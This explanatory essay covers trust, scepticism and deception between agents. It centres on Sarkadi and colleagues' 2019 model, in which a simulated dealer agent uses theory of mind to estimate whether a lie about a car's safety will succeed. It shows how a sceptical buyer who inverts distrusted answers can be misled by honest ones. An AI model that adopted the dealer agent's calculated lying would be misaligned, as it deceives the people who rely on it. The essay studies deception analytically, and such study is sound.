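# How scepticism can harm agents: trust, distrust and deception in negotiation and cooperation

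## What do trust, distrust and scepticism mean for an agent?

Trust is one agent's readiness to rely on what another agent says or does. An agent is anything that acts on its beliefs to pursue goals, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Agents that bargain or work together can rarely check everything they hear, so each has to decide how much to believe the others.

A buyer asks a car dealer whether a car is safe. Only the dealer knows, and the dealer earns money from a sale. The familiar risk is that the dealer lies, and the buyer believes the lie and pays for a dangerous car. But the car may well be safe, and a buyer who disbelieves a true answer goes home without a good car or pays a mechanic to confirm what the dealer said.

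### An estimate, a threshold and an act

Everyday talk of trust does not separate an estimate, an attitude and an act. The estimate is the trust level, a number from 0 to 1 for how reliable a buyer thinks a dealer's answer is. The attitude is the trust threshold, the level the buyer requires before believing the answer. Suppose two buyers both put the dealer at 0.6. A credulous buyer with a threshold of 0.25 believes the answer, while a sceptical buyer with a threshold of 0.75 does not. *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) uses these two thresholds for its simulated car buyers, but they are modelling choices and are not based on measurements. The sceptical buyer need not think any worse of the dealer than the credulous one does. If 0.6 is the probability that the answer is true, both buyers think it more likely true than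 false, and they differ only in how probable it must be before they believe it.

The act is relying on the answer, which here means buying the car. It is all or nothing, although estimates come in degrees. In *Can We See It?*, a chapter of his textbook on trust, the computer scientist Marsh gives the example of parents who, having left a babysitter in charge, do not run back from the cinema every minute to check whether the probability of good behaviour has changed. Belief alone also does not determine the act. A buyer may believe the dealer but find the car too expensive, and a buyer who needs a car tonight may buy one despite doubting the answer.

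Where the estimate comes from was once a matter of dispute. The economist Oliver Williamson held that the word trust adds nothing to the description of a calculated risk. Against him, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, argued that the probability has to come from somewhere, and that it comes from beliefs about the partner. They imagine an anxious father whose daughter is out with a boy from her brother's school. The father does not ask his son for the probability of an assault. He asks what the boy is like. In their account, to trust is to hold a set of such beliefs, among them that the partner can do the thing, intends to do it and will not change his mind, and then to rely on him. They turn this into a product:

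trust level = opportunity × ability × intention × persistence

Each factor is the trusting agent's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the partner has the opportunity to act, is able to act, intends to act and will persist. The formula assumes that the four factors are independent, which is a strong assumption because a partner who lacks the ability may well lose the will. Under this formula, small doubts compound quickly. An agent that assigns 0.9 to every factor gets a trust level of about 0.66, so a sceptical agent with a threshold of 0.75 rejects a partner even though it has no serious doubt about any single factor.

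The reasons behind an estimate of trust matter as well as its size. A buyer might trust two dealers equally, one because he knows little about cars and the other because he knows them well but isn't fully honest. The buyer would want a mechanic's report when dealing with the first, and a written guarantee or some other incentive for honesty when dealing with the second.

Castelfranchi and Falcone treat the threshold as a separate matter of how much risk the individual agent will accept. They allow for losses so bad that the agent will not risk them, however unlikely they are and however large the possible gain. The threshold a rational agent would choose depends on how much each kind of error harms it.

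### What an agent can do with a statement it distrusts

An agent whose trust level falls below its threshold must still decide how to respond to what it heard. It can suspend belief, leaving its opinion as it was before the dealer spoke. It can invert the statement and believe the opposite, so that when the dealer calls the car safe, the buyer concludes that it is unsafe. It can also pay to check the claim or walk away from the deal.

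Suspension and inversion lead to very different beliefs. Jøsang, Marsh and Pope define both in *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation*, using subjective logic, where an opinion divides a total of 1 among belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Suppose the buyer's opinion of the dealer's word is 0.1 belief, 0.8 disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty, and the dealer states with fair confidence (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) that the car is safe. The table shows the buyer's resulting opinion of the car under each rule.

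| Response to the distrusted answer | Belief that the car is safe | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| Inversion | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.19 |

Under suspension, the dealer's answer leaves the buyer knowing almost nothing about the car, while under inversion the same answer leaves the buyer fairly convinced that the car is dangerous.

Each rule suits a different kind of source. Suspension suits a dealer who does not know whether the car is safe, because his answer carries no information. Inversion suits a dealer who consistently says the opposite of what he thinks, because the buyer can flip his answers and learn as much as from an honest dealer. Jøsang and colleagues advise using inversion only in situations where a source could plausibly behave this way. The simulated buyers of Sarkadi and colleagues invert every answer they distrust, so an honest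 answer can lead them to a false belief.

Marsh makes a related distinction between two conditions that are both called distrust. The first, which he calls untrust, is having some trust in someone but too little for the task at hand. For example, Marsh's own partner would let him cook her dinner but not operate on her brain. The second, distrust proper, is the expectation that someone will act against one's interests, and Marsh gives it its own range on the scale, from −1 to 0. Only distrust proper gives a buyer any grounds for inversion, and even then the buyer must believe that the dealer is well informed and intends to mislead.

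Checking is often the safe course, but it takes time and money and can damage the relationship. Marsh places "trust, but verify", Ronald Reagan's phrase from the nuclear arms talks of the 1980s, below the threshold, because whoever must verify does not yet trust. Castelfranchi and Falcone write that an agent with too little trust misses good partners, waits for ever more proof, and uses controls that waste resources and cause conflict. They argue that an agent should gather more evidence only if the next piece is worth more to the decision than the resources needed to get it.

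### Lying, deception and mixed motives

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the listener to believe. A car dealer who knows that the brakes are worn but says they are fine is lying. Deception is a broader category, which *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence* (Sarkadi, 2024) defines as an intentional attempt to make another agent believe something the deceiver thinks is false, in order to achieve some further goal. The dealer could deceive the buyer without lying by truthfully saying that the car passed its last inspection and leaving out that the brakes failed on Tuesday. A dealer who says something false after misreading the service record is not deceiving the buyer, because the error is unintentional.

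An older, broader definition by the philosophers Chisholm and Feehan, which Sarkadi quotes, also counts as deception causing someone to give up a true belief or keeping them from acquiring one. By this definition, a rival who knows the dealer is honest but persuades the buyer otherwise is also a deceiver, and the false belief he causes is a form of distrust.

Deceiving on purpose requires a theory of mind, a model of what another agent believes, wants and intends. The dealer selling the car with bad brakes uses one when he judges that the buyer does not know about them and will buy any car that seems safe. The buyer also uses one when thinking that the dealer wants his commission. Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that trust itself requires a theory of mind, because a belief about a partner's willingness is a belief about the partner's mind.

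Most of the interesting cases are mixed-motive games, where the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Suppose the dealer would accept 8,000 for the car and the buyer would pay up to 10,000. Both are better off with any price in between than with no sale, so they share an interest in agreeing, but whatever one gains on the price, the other loses. The buyer would have only honest mistakes to fear if their interests coincided entirely, and the dealer would have no reason to tell the buyer anything useful if they conflicted entirely. In a mixed-motive game, some of what the dealer says is worth believing, and the buyer has to work out which part.

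### The four outcomes

Whether the answer is true and whether the buyer believes it are separate questions, and together they give four outcomes.

| | The buyer believes the dealer | The buyer does not believe the dealer |
|---|---|---|
| **The car is safe, as the dealer says** | Rightful trust: the buyer gets a sound car | Wrongful distrust: the buyer loses a good deal or pays for a needless check |
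| **The car is unsafe, and the dealer calls it safe** | Wrongful trust: the buyer pays for a dangerous car | Rightful distrust: the buyer avoids a dangerous car |

Marsh illustrates misplaced trust and misplaced distrust with a man named Bob. Bob gives a letter with money in it to Chuck, who steals the money and throws the letter in a ditch. Bob also takes an instant dislike to Derek, who is entirely trustworthy, and never gives him a chance to show it. The aim is calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches the evidence about a partner and the harm each error would cause.

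Raising an agent's threshold for trust reduces wrongful trust but increases wrongful distrust, and lowering it does the reverse. To make fewer errors of both kinds, an agent has to get better at telling true statements from false ones, and people are not good at this. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* reports figures from Bond and DePaulo, who pooled more than 200 studies of lie detection and found that untrained people were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, which means they believed 53% of the lies, just eight percentage points below the rate for truths. A trusting disposition does not seem to widen this gap. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* reviews earlier replication work, which found that people who are generally more trusting believe more of what they hear but are no better or worse at spotting lies.

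The more common error depends on the setting. In those laboratory studies, people leaned towards belief. When judging information online, they seem to lean towards disbelief. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants, who rejected true information more often than they accepted falsehoods.

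### Is belief the default?

In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that people presume honesty unless something triggers suspicion. Until then, it does not even occur to them that a speaker might be lying. This leaves them open to deception, but Levine does not consider the lean towards belief a defect, because it makes communication possible and is usually correct, since most people are honest most of the time. In his first experiment on the subject, participants still leaned towards belief even after the researchers deliberately made them suspicious.

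Levine (2021) points out in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that how well believing by default works depends on how many messages are honest. If nine messages in ten are true, a listener who believes everything is right 90% of the time. A listener who sorted truths from lies at the rates Bond and DePaulo found would be right about 60% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of believing everything, because people in lie-detection experiments expect more lies than they would in everyday life, and because believing one lie may do more harm than rejecting many truths.

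Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, doubt that people first believe a message and only then scrutinise it. They ask how people could notice that a message needs examining unless they were already on the watch. They also question the best-known experiment in favour of automatic belief. Daniel Gilbert's group showed participants made-up facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When the experimenters distracted participants during the signal, the participants tended to remember false statements as true. But they had no reason to care whether these statements were true. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment with statements whose falsity would matter, such as the claim that Patrick is a good father, the automatic acceptance disappeared.

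Instead of default belief, Sperber and colleagues propose epistemic vigilance, a set of mental mechanisms that monitor the risk of being misinformed. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide but still watch everyone's path, paying more attention when someone looks drunk or angry. Vigilance is the opposite of blind trust, but it is compatible with trust. It also differs from scepticism in the sense of a high threshold for trust. A vigilant buyer adjusts their level of trust by looking for signs that this dealer is or is not reliable about this car, while a sceptical buyer requires more reliability from every dealer and can do so without having looked closely at any of them.

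### Artificial agents

Software agents now face the buyer's problem on other people's behalf. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal assistant, built on a language model, that arranges its user's week with other people. Some of those people may misstate their constraints to get a more convenient slot. If the assistant accepts every claimed conflict, it gives away its user's time, but if it accepts none, it will struggle to fix a meeting. Mirsky and colleagues name appropriate reliance, rather than maximum acceptance, as the design objective.

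A person's threshold comes from temperament and experience, while an artificial agent's comes largely from the people who build and deploy it. In a hand-written program, it may be an explicit number, like the simulated car buyer's 0.75. In a language-model agent, it is harder to locate because both training and the prompt's instructions shape it. A company that tells its purchasing agent to treat every supplier's claim as a possible lie raises the threshold for honest and dishonest suppliers alike, in every negotiation the agent conducts.

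## How can an honest answer mislead a sceptical agent?

An honest answer can mislead a sceptical agent if the agent responds to a statement it distrusts by believing the opposite. When a dealer admits that a car is unsafe and the buyer thinks the admission is a lie, the buyer concludes that the car is safe. Sarkadi and colleagues found this effect in 2019 in a formal model of two agents, a deceiver named Donald and a questioner named Ivan. They wanted to describe how a machine could deceive by reasoning about another agent's mind, and they considered their most interesting result to be the cases in which Donald tells the truth and still achieves his goal.

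### Donald and Ivan

Ivan wants to know whether a car is safe, and he believes he should buy it if it is. Donald, the dealer, believes the car is unsafe and that Ivan should not buy it, but he wants Ivan to believe that he should. Donald can answer either "it is safe" or "it is unsafe". Sarkadi and colleagues use the car as an illustration, but they write the problem in logical symbols, so the same reasoning applies to any question whose answer leads the questioner to a further conclusion.

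They set three conditions for an exchange that could end in deception. Ivan must know that he lacks a piece of information, because otherwise he would have no reason to ask. He must not already have in mind the conclusion Donald wants him to reach. Donald must also have a theory of mind of Ivan, because a dealer who had no idea how Ivan reasons could lead him to a particular false belief only by luck.

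Donald's theory of mind has two parts. One is a set of beliefs about Ivan, such as that Ivan thinks safe cars are worth buying. The other is a simulation in which Donald supposes he has given a certain answer, adds it to what he thinks Ivan believes, and works out what Ivan would conclude. Ivan's model of Donald contains only the belief that Donald knows whether the car is safe.

With these beliefs, Donald can try to deceive only by lying, although Sarkadi and colleagues note that with other beliefs, the true answer could be the deceptive one.

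### How each agent decides

Three numbers between 0 and 1 describe the relationship. Ivan's trust in Donald's answer is α. Donald cannot see α directly, and his skill at reading it, called communicative skill, is β. His confidence in his own model of Ivan's mind is γ. Sarkadi and colleagues take trust and skill from Interpersonal Deception Theory, which comes from communication research and describes how people's social skills and mental effort affect deceptive conversations. They add γ themselves. They do not model where these numbers come from.

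Donald multiplies them to estimate his chance of deceiving Ivan, which the model calls θ:

θ = α × β × γ

If Ivan's trust level is 0.4 and Donald's skill is 0.8, Donald estimates Ivan's trust at 0.32. He then scales that estimate down further for any doubt about how Ivan reasons.

A cautious Donald lies only if θ is at least 0.75, because he would rather be honest than get caught. A reckless Donald lies if θ is at least 0.25. Ivan accepts the answer if his trust, α, is at least 0.75 when he is sceptical, or at least 0.25 when he is credulous. Otherwise, he inverts the answer.

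Both versions of Donald are unscrupulous. They want Ivan to buy the car, and they tell the truth only when a lie seems too unlikely to work.

### The worked example

Sarkadi and colleagues go through one run in detail, with a cautious Donald, a sceptical Ivan, α at 0.4, and β and γ both at 0.8. Told as a car sale, it goes like this:

1. Ivan asks Donald whether the car is safe.
2. Donald imagines answering "unsafe". He assumes that Ivan would believe him, and sees that Ivan would then have no reason to buy.
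3. Donald imagines answering "safe". Ivan would believe that too, and would conclude that he should buy the car. This is the belief Donald wants him to have.
4. Donald estimates the lie's chance of success as 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.26.
5. Because 0.26 is below his threshold of 0.75, Donald gives up on the lie and says that the car is unsafe, which is what he believes.
6. Ivan hears "unsafe" and checks his trust level. At 0.4 it is below his threshold of 0.75, so he decides that the car is safe.
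7. Since Ivan thinks he should buy a safe car, he concludes that he should buy this one.

Ivan now holds the false belief that Donald wanted him to hold and had stopped trying to give him.

Donald does not anticipate this, because whenever he simulates Ivan's mind, he assumes that Ivan will believe what he hears. He takes Ivan's low trust into account only at step 4, where it makes the lie less likely to work, and he never considers how a distrustful Ivan would interpret the truth. A dealer who did consider this could tell the truth in order to mislead Ivan, but Sarkadi and colleagues point out that he would need a higher order of theory of mind than Donald has. They left such agents for future work, and *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* later studied deception in simulated societies whose members had different levels of theory of mind.

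With the same numbers, a reckless Donald would have lied and called the car safe, because the exact value of θ, 0.256, is just above his threshold of 0.25. Ivan would have inverted the lie, decided that the car was unsafe and kept his money. The same level of distrust that lets a timid Donald mislead Ivan would therefore have protected him from a reckless one.

### The outcomes for every pairing

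Sarkadi and colleagues repeat the analysis for every pairing of a cautious or reckless Donald with a sceptical or credulous Ivan, and for trust levels and estimates on either side of the thresholds. Three of the sixteen resulting combinations cannot occur, and the table shows the other thirteen. "Misled" means Ivan reached the false conclusion after an honest answer, and "deceived" means he reached it after a lie.

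| Donald | Ivan | Ivan's trust (α) | Donald's estimate (θ) | Donald's answer | Ivan's response | Result for Ivan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Sceptical | Below 0.75 | Below 0.75 | Honest | Inverts it | Misled |
| Cautious | Sceptical | 0.75 or more | Below 0.75 | Honest | Believes it | Right |
| Cautious | Sceptical | 0.75 or more | 0.75 or more | Lie | Believes it | Deceived |
| Cautious | Credulous | Below 0.25 | Below 0.75 | Honest | Inverts it | Misled |
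| Cautious | Credulous | 0.25 or more | Below 0.75 | Honest | Believes it | Right |
| Cautious | Credulous | 0.25 or more | 0.75 or more | Lie | Believes it | Deceived |
| Reckless | Sceptical | Below 0.75 | Below 0.25 | Honest | Inverts it | Misled |
| Reckless | Sceptical | Below 0.75 | 0.25 or more | Lie | Inverts it | Right |
| Reckless | Sceptical | 0.75 or more | Below 0.25 | Honest | Believes it | Right |
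| Reckless | Sceptical | 0.75 or more | 0.25 or more | Lie | Believes it | Deceived |
| Reckless | Credulous | Below 0.25 | Below 0.25 | Honest | Inverts it | Misled |
| Reckless | Credulous | 0.25 or more | Below 0.25 | Honest | Believes it | Right |
| Reckless | Credulous | 0.25 or more | 0.25 or more | Lie | Believes it | Deceived |

Ivan disbelieves Donald in five of the thirteen rows, and in four of those five Donald was telling the truth.

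Scepticism never helps against a cautious Donald. Since β and γ cannot exceed 1, θ cannot exceed α. If Ivan's trust is below 0.75, θ must be too, so a cautious Donald tells the truth. A sceptical Ivan disbelieves him when, and only when, trust is below 0.75, so he rejects only true answers and believes every lie he hears. A credulous Ivan whose trust lies between 0.25 and 0.75 would correctly accept the same honest answers. At 0.75 or above, the two Ivans behave identically.

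A cautious Donald seldom lies anyway. If α, β and γ were equal, each would have to be about 0.91 before he risked lying.

Scepticism does help Ivan against a reckless Donald. If Ivan's trust is 0.5 and β and γ are both 0.8, then θ is 0.32 and Donald lies. A sceptical Ivan rejects the lie, while a credulous one believes it. If β and γ are both 0.6, θ drops to 0.18 and Donald tells the truth, which the credulous Ivan believes and the sceptical one wrongly rejects. Donald therefore does better against a sceptic when he is less skilled and less confident.

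A high threshold also doesn't protect Ivan from a liar he trusts. In one case from Sarkadi and colleagues, a reckless Donald is selling an unsafe BMW to a sceptical Ivan, and α, β and γ are all 0.8. Donald's estimate is 0.51, so he says the car is safe. Ivan's trust is above even his high threshold, so he believes Donald and concludes that he should buy.

The same reasoning works for thresholds other than 0.25 and 0.75. If Ivan's threshold is no higher than Donald's, any trust level low enough to make Ivan disbelieve is also low enough to make Donald honest, so Ivan's disbelief is always a mistake. Disbelief can be right only if Ivan's threshold is higher than Donald's. Of the four pairings, only the sceptical Ivan and the reckless Donald meet this condition, and even then Donald may still be honest, in which case disbelieving him is a mistake.

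An honest answer can also mislead a credulous Ivan if his trust is below 0.25. Sarkadi and colleagues call only the sceptic's cases unintended deception and list the credulous Ivan's simply as deception, although in both Donald decides not to lie and Ivan inverts the truth and reaches the false conclusion. Scepticism widens the range of trust levels at which an honest answer can mislead Ivan, from those below 0.25 to those below 0.75.

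How much this matters depends on how often each trust level occurs, which the model does not specify. As a rough guide, suppose α, β and γ are independent and all their values are equally likely. Against a cautious Donald, an honest answer would then mislead a sceptical Ivan in 75% of encounters and a credulous one in 25%, while lies would occur in well under 1%. Against a reckless Donald, scepticism would reduce successful lies from 16% of encounters to 9%, but honest answers would mislead Ivan in 68% of encounters instead of 25%. Real encounters are unlikely to be spread so evenly across trust levels. If most buyers trusted most dealers at 0.8 or more, a sceptical Ivan and a credulous one would hardly differ.

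### What the result depends on

The result depends on Ivan believing the opposite of any statement he distrusts. If he suspended belief instead, nothing would lead him to conclude that he should buy the car. He would avoid the false belief in all four rows where he is misled, and he would still not believe the lie in the one row where his disbelief is right. However, he would gain nothing from a true warning.

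Sarkadi and colleagues have two reasons for making Ivan invert. They interpret Interpersonal Deception Theory to mean that trust determines whether an agent believes a statement or chooses to believe its opposite. They also give Ivan the goal of ending his ignorance about whether the car is safe, which he achieves by believing either answer, even the wrong one. If his goal were a true belief, he would have more reason to leave the question open. Whether inversion is rational depends on how the source behaves, but Ivan inverts whenever his trust is below his threshold, including at 0.7.

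An agent can still come to harm without inverting the honest answer, if that answer is a warning and not acting on it is dangerous enough. In *Four Bridges* (2026), a game played by language-model agents, agents that voiced doubts about an honest warning entered the deadly room about twice as often as those that did not.

The formula for θ also biases the comparison against scepticism. Because Donald multiplies, any lack of skill or confidence lowers his estimate and makes him more honest. But a dealer who is bad at reading people could just as easily overestimate how much they trust him. If Ivan's trust were 0.5 and a cautious Donald wrongly thought success was almost certain, Donald would lie and a sceptical Ivan would be right to reject the lie, but the formula rules this out. Ivan would have rejected a lie in all three of the impossible combinations, so the model excludes most of the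 cases in which his distrust would have helped him.

Ivan is also an unusual buyer, because he distrusts Donald but has no idea what Donald wants. Many buyers would find a dealer more believable if he called his own car unsafe, because that goes against his interest. Ivan cannot reason this way, so the result fits some settings better than a used-car sale. For example, someone buying a company may hear from an adviser that a large tax bill is coming, and not know whether the adviser gains if the sale goes through or if it collapses.

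Ivan also cannot detect lies. Whether he disbelieves Donald depends only on α, which is the same whether the answer is true or false. Sarkadi's research plan, *Deception* (2018), proposed making deceptive agents interact with agents that detect deception. In his chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI*, edited by Castagna, Mosca and colleagues (2020), Sarkadi distinguishes an agent that can detect deception from one that merely tends to believe or disbelieve what it hears, and he does not say that the 2019 model includes detection. The model therefore shows that a high threshold can harm an agent that cannot tell true answers from false ones.

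Finally, the model shows that an honest answer can mislead a sceptical agent under the rules it assumes, but it does so by listing possible cases, not by experiment. Sarkadi and colleagues wrote it as a working program in Jason, a language for programming agents, which confirms that the rules are precise enough for a computer to follow but not that people or other software behave this way. The model has no payoffs, so it cannot measure the harm from a wasted warning or a dangerous car, and it has no frequencies, so it cannot be used to estimate how often honest answers mislead. It also covers only a single meeting, so it leaves out what would happen if Ivan drove the car, found out about the brakes and reconsidered what Donald told him. Five years later, Sarkadi still listed it as an open question how trust, and each side's model of the other, would change over repeated encounters.

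### Is it deception if nobody meant to deceive?

The term "unintended deception" is hard to reconcile with the definition of deception that Sarkadi and colleagues adopt, which requires intent. The cautious Donald briefly intended to deceive Ivan, but gave up the plan before he spoke. Sarkadi and colleagues also count a false belief in Ivan as the product of a deceptive interaction only if it results from something Donald did after reasoning deceptively. Donald's honest answer does not meet this condition, because in his own simulation it was the answer that would not get him what he wanted.

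The outcome does satisfy their separate definition of successful deception, which requires only that Ivan ends up with a belief that Donald wants him to have and thinks is false. Sarkadi later described the model as separating whether deception succeeded from whether anyone intended it. Unintended deception is then deception that succeeds without anyone attempting it. This category is coherent, but its name suggests that Donald did something to Ivan, when it was Ivan who made the mistake.

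Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can deceive by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the example of Steffi, who tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians" on Friday. She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul takes her to mean C. S. Lewis, so her true statement leaves him with a false belief. Some philosophers would say that Steffi inadvertently deceived Paul. Many others hold that deception has to be intentional, and would say only that Steffi misled Paul and that Donald misled Ivan.

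Unlike Steffi, who did not want Paul to get it wrong, Donald very much wanted Ivan to believe that he should buy the car. But wanting something to happen differs from intending to bring it about. A man who hopes his rival will miss a train, but truthfully tells him when it leaves, has not sabotaged the journey if the rival refuses to believe him.

A third view defines deception by function instead of intention. Krstić, in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, argues that behaviour is deceptive if its function is to mislead, whether or not the person intends this. He takes the idea from biology. Hog-nosed snakes play dead because doing so has misled predators in the past, so a snake that plays dead deceives predators, although it presumably does not intend to. Misleading someone by accident is still not deception on this account, so Donald's first honest answer to a sceptic would not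 count. But suppose Donald's admissions kept helping him sell cars to sceptical buyers, and he fell into the habit of making them without ever working out why they helped. Misleading buyers could then become the function of his honesty, and by Krstić's standard he would be deceiving them with true statements, without intending to.

The label matters most when we have to decide who is to blame. In the handbook chapter, Sarkadi argues that models of deception should be able to represent unintended cases, because we need to know whether to hold an agent that can deceive responsible for what it does. Someone who looked only at the result of the sale would see that the dealer wanted to sell an unsafe car and that the buyer came to believe he should buy it, and might well conclude that the dealer had lied. A record of the conversation would clear the dealer of lying, though not necessarily of all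 blame.

### Free rewards for deceivers

Sarkadi and colleagues argue that agents biased towards scepticism are prone to deceive themselves and to help real deceivers reach goals that the deceivers are not actively pursuing. They say the sceptic offers the deceiver a "free-reward", because the deceiver gets what he wants without the costs of deception. They add that this holds only if there are payoffs and costs, which their model does not include.

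Lying may be riskier for Donald than telling the truth. Interpersonal Deception Theory holds that the more information a deceiver has to keep track of, the more likely he is to let something slip and get caught. The model leaves this out, but Donald has no story to keep straight if he tells the truth. If the brakes fail and Ivan comes back angry, he can also reply that he warned him, whereas if he had lied, he would face a demand for a refund and might lose his reputation.

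The authors consider this important for artificial agents that have to reach agreements, cooperate or deal socially with others, because deceptive agents might exploit how trusting or sceptical a partner is, intentionally or not. They expected at the outset that people may well become sceptical of AI as machines gain the ability to deceive. They do not recommend making agents credulous instead, and their results would not support it, since a credulous Ivan believes every lie a reckless Donald tells.

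Applying the result to bargaining takes some extrapolation, because Donald and Ivan never discuss a price or make each other an offer. A comparable negotiation might involve a supplier who wants an order but cannot deliver before July. She considers promising June, decides that the purchaser would probably detect the lie, and admits that June is impossible. The purchaser has heard many suppliers claim that a date was impossible so that they could charge a rush fee. He decides that she can deliver in June and plans his production around that date. The supplier gets the order, and the purchaser's factory stands idle for a month. Inversion is more plausible here than in the car sale, because the purchaser can think of a reason for her to lie about being unable to deliver in June.

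The same error can occur in cooperation, when nobody is trying to deceive Ivan. His response depends only on how much he trusts the speaker, not on what the speaker wants. If a friend he trusted at 0.4 had warned him about the same car, Ivan would have inverted the warning in the same way and concluded that he should buy it, even though the friend had nothing to gain from the mistake.

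## When is it rational to disbelieve, and when to believe the opposite?

A listener should believe the opposite of a statement only if the source is more likely to be wrong than right, or if the listener already had strong reasons to think the statement false. Declining to act on a statement is reasonable much more often, because it also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Ivan, the simulated car buyer, uses one threshold for both decisions. This is a mistake according to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

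### A test for inversion

Suppose a source answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability q, whichever answer is correct. A listener who gave "yes" a probability of p beforehand should, on hearing "yes", change it to

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

If the listener had no leaning either way, p is 0.5 and the result is q, the chance that the speaker is right. A buyer who knows nothing about a car and hears "unsafe" from a dealer who is right 70% of the time should think it 70% likely that the car is unsafe. Such a listener should believe the opposite of what they hear only when q is below 0.5, and suspend judgement only when it is exactly 0.5.

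Ivan inverts at 0.7, meaning he believes the opposite of the answer he is given. If that number is his probability that the answer is true, he believes something to which he gives a probability of only 0.3. In effect, he is sceptical of what Donald tells him but credulous about its negation, because he requires a probability of 0.75 to believe the statement but believes the negation at anything above 0.25.

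A listener with a strong prior opinion can disbelieve a speaker, as Ivan does, without making his mistake. A buyer who is already 90% sure that the car is safe, and hears "unsafe" from the same 70% dealer, should lower her confidence to about 79%. She still thinks the car is safe, but the dealer's answer has made her less sure of it. The same answer makes Ivan, who had no prior opinion, more sure that the car is safe.

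The test makes it hard to justify believing the opposite of what a dealer says. For example, a buyer might think a dealer could be an honest expert who is always right, a guesser who is right half the time, or a consistent liar who is always wrong. The possibility of a guesser moves q towards 0.5 but never past it, so q falls below 0.5 only if the buyer thinks the dealer is more likely to be a consistent liar than an honest expert.

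A dealer's reliability can also differ between his two answers, which a single q does not capture. Suppose half the cars on a lot are unsafe, and the dealer calls every safe car safe but also calls 80% of the unsafe ones safe. He is right 60% of the time overall. When he says "safe", the probability that the car is safe rises only from 50% to 56%. When he says "unsafe", he is certainly right, because he never says it of a safe car. A sceptical Ivan who trusted this dealer at 0.6 would invert both answers, even though "unsafe" is always correct.

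### If trust is not a probability

Ivan's defenders could reply that a trust level doesn't have to be a probability of truth. The 2019 model does not define it as one, and when Donald estimates his chance of success, he treats Ivan's trust more like the chance that Ivan will accept an answer.

Other readings of the number do not justify inversion, though. If trust is the probability that the dealer is an honest expert, and he otherwise guesses, then q is (1 + trust) / 2, which is never below 0.5. At a trust level of 0.4, the dealer would be right 70% of the time. On Marsh's scale, only a value below zero could justify inversion, and Ivan's trust never falls below zero.

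The number might instead measure only Ivan's readiness to take Donald's word. In that case Ivan does not contradict himself, but he has no grounds for concluding that the car is safe, because his unwillingness to believe Donald's claim that it is unsafe is not evidence of its safety.

### More than two possible answers

Disbelieving an answer points to a specific alternative only when the question has two possible answers. If a supplier says she will deliver in July and the purchaser disbelieves her, he still has to choose among the other months.

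Suppose four months were equally likely beforehand, and the supplier, when wrong, is equally likely to name any of the wrong months. If her answer of July is right with probability 0.4, each of the other months has probability 0.2. July is still the best guess, even though she is wrong more often than right. In general, with n possible answers, the stated one stays the most likely until q drops below 1/n. Even if the purchaser knew she was wrong, he could rule out only July and would still have to guess among the other three months.

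The buyer can do better if he knows which way the supplier is likely to err. A supplier who wants the order will name a month that is too early rather than too late, so "July" probably means July or later. He needs a model of her motives to infer this, since distrust alone is not enough.

### How sure to be before acting

To find the right threshold for acting on a statement, let G be what the agent gains by relying on a true statement and L what it loses by relying on a false one, and let not relying bring neither gain nor loss. Relying then brings qG − (1 − q)L on average, which is at least zero when

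q ≥ L / (G + L)

If the gain is 3 and the loss is 1, the threshold is 0.25. If the gain is 1 and the loss is 3, it is 0.75. The credulous Ivan uses the first threshold and the sceptical Ivan uses the second, so each threshold suits some stakes and works poorly at others. Suppose a statement is 60% likely to be true. With the first stakes, relying on it gains 1.4 on average, but a sceptical agent misses this gain because it doesn't rely on the statement. With the second stakes, a credulous agent relies on it and loses 0.6 on average.

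No single threshold is right for every decision by the same person. A buyer who stands to save 1,000 on a car but would put the harm from failed brakes at 99,000 should want a probability of 0.99. The same buyer might sensibly take the same dealer's word about the radio at 0.3. (The option of paying for an inspection changes the sum again.)

In the worked example from the 2019 model, Ivan trusts Donald, a car dealer, at 0.4, and Donald says that the car is unsafe. If 0.4 is the probability that Donald's statement is true, Ivan should think the car 60% likely to be safe, which favours inversion. But if he has sceptical stakes, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 3, he should not buy a car unless it is at least 75% likely to be safe. Applying this threshold to the purchase would have stopped him from buying the unsafe car. Ivan instead applies it to Donald's statement, so he rejects the warning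 and buys the car.

### Catching lies and merely suspecting them

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. With it, they can measure a listener's readiness to disbelieve separately from the ability to disbelieve the right statements. In this model, each message gives the listener some amount of evidence of lying, and the listener calls the message a lie when that evidence passes a cut-off.

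Let H be the share of lies that the listener calls lies, and FA, for false alarms, the share of truths that the listener calls lies. The standard formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them for its own subject, the decision of a language model when to act, are

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)
c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the listener can tell lies from truths, and is zero when the listener can't tell them apart at all. With H and FA defined this way, the criterion, c, is positive when the listener leans towards belief and negative when the listener leans towards suspicion.

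*Deceptively simple* points out that a high percentage score doesn't always mean a listener can tell lies from truths. The listener in Levine's comparison had no such ability and scored 90% by believing everything.

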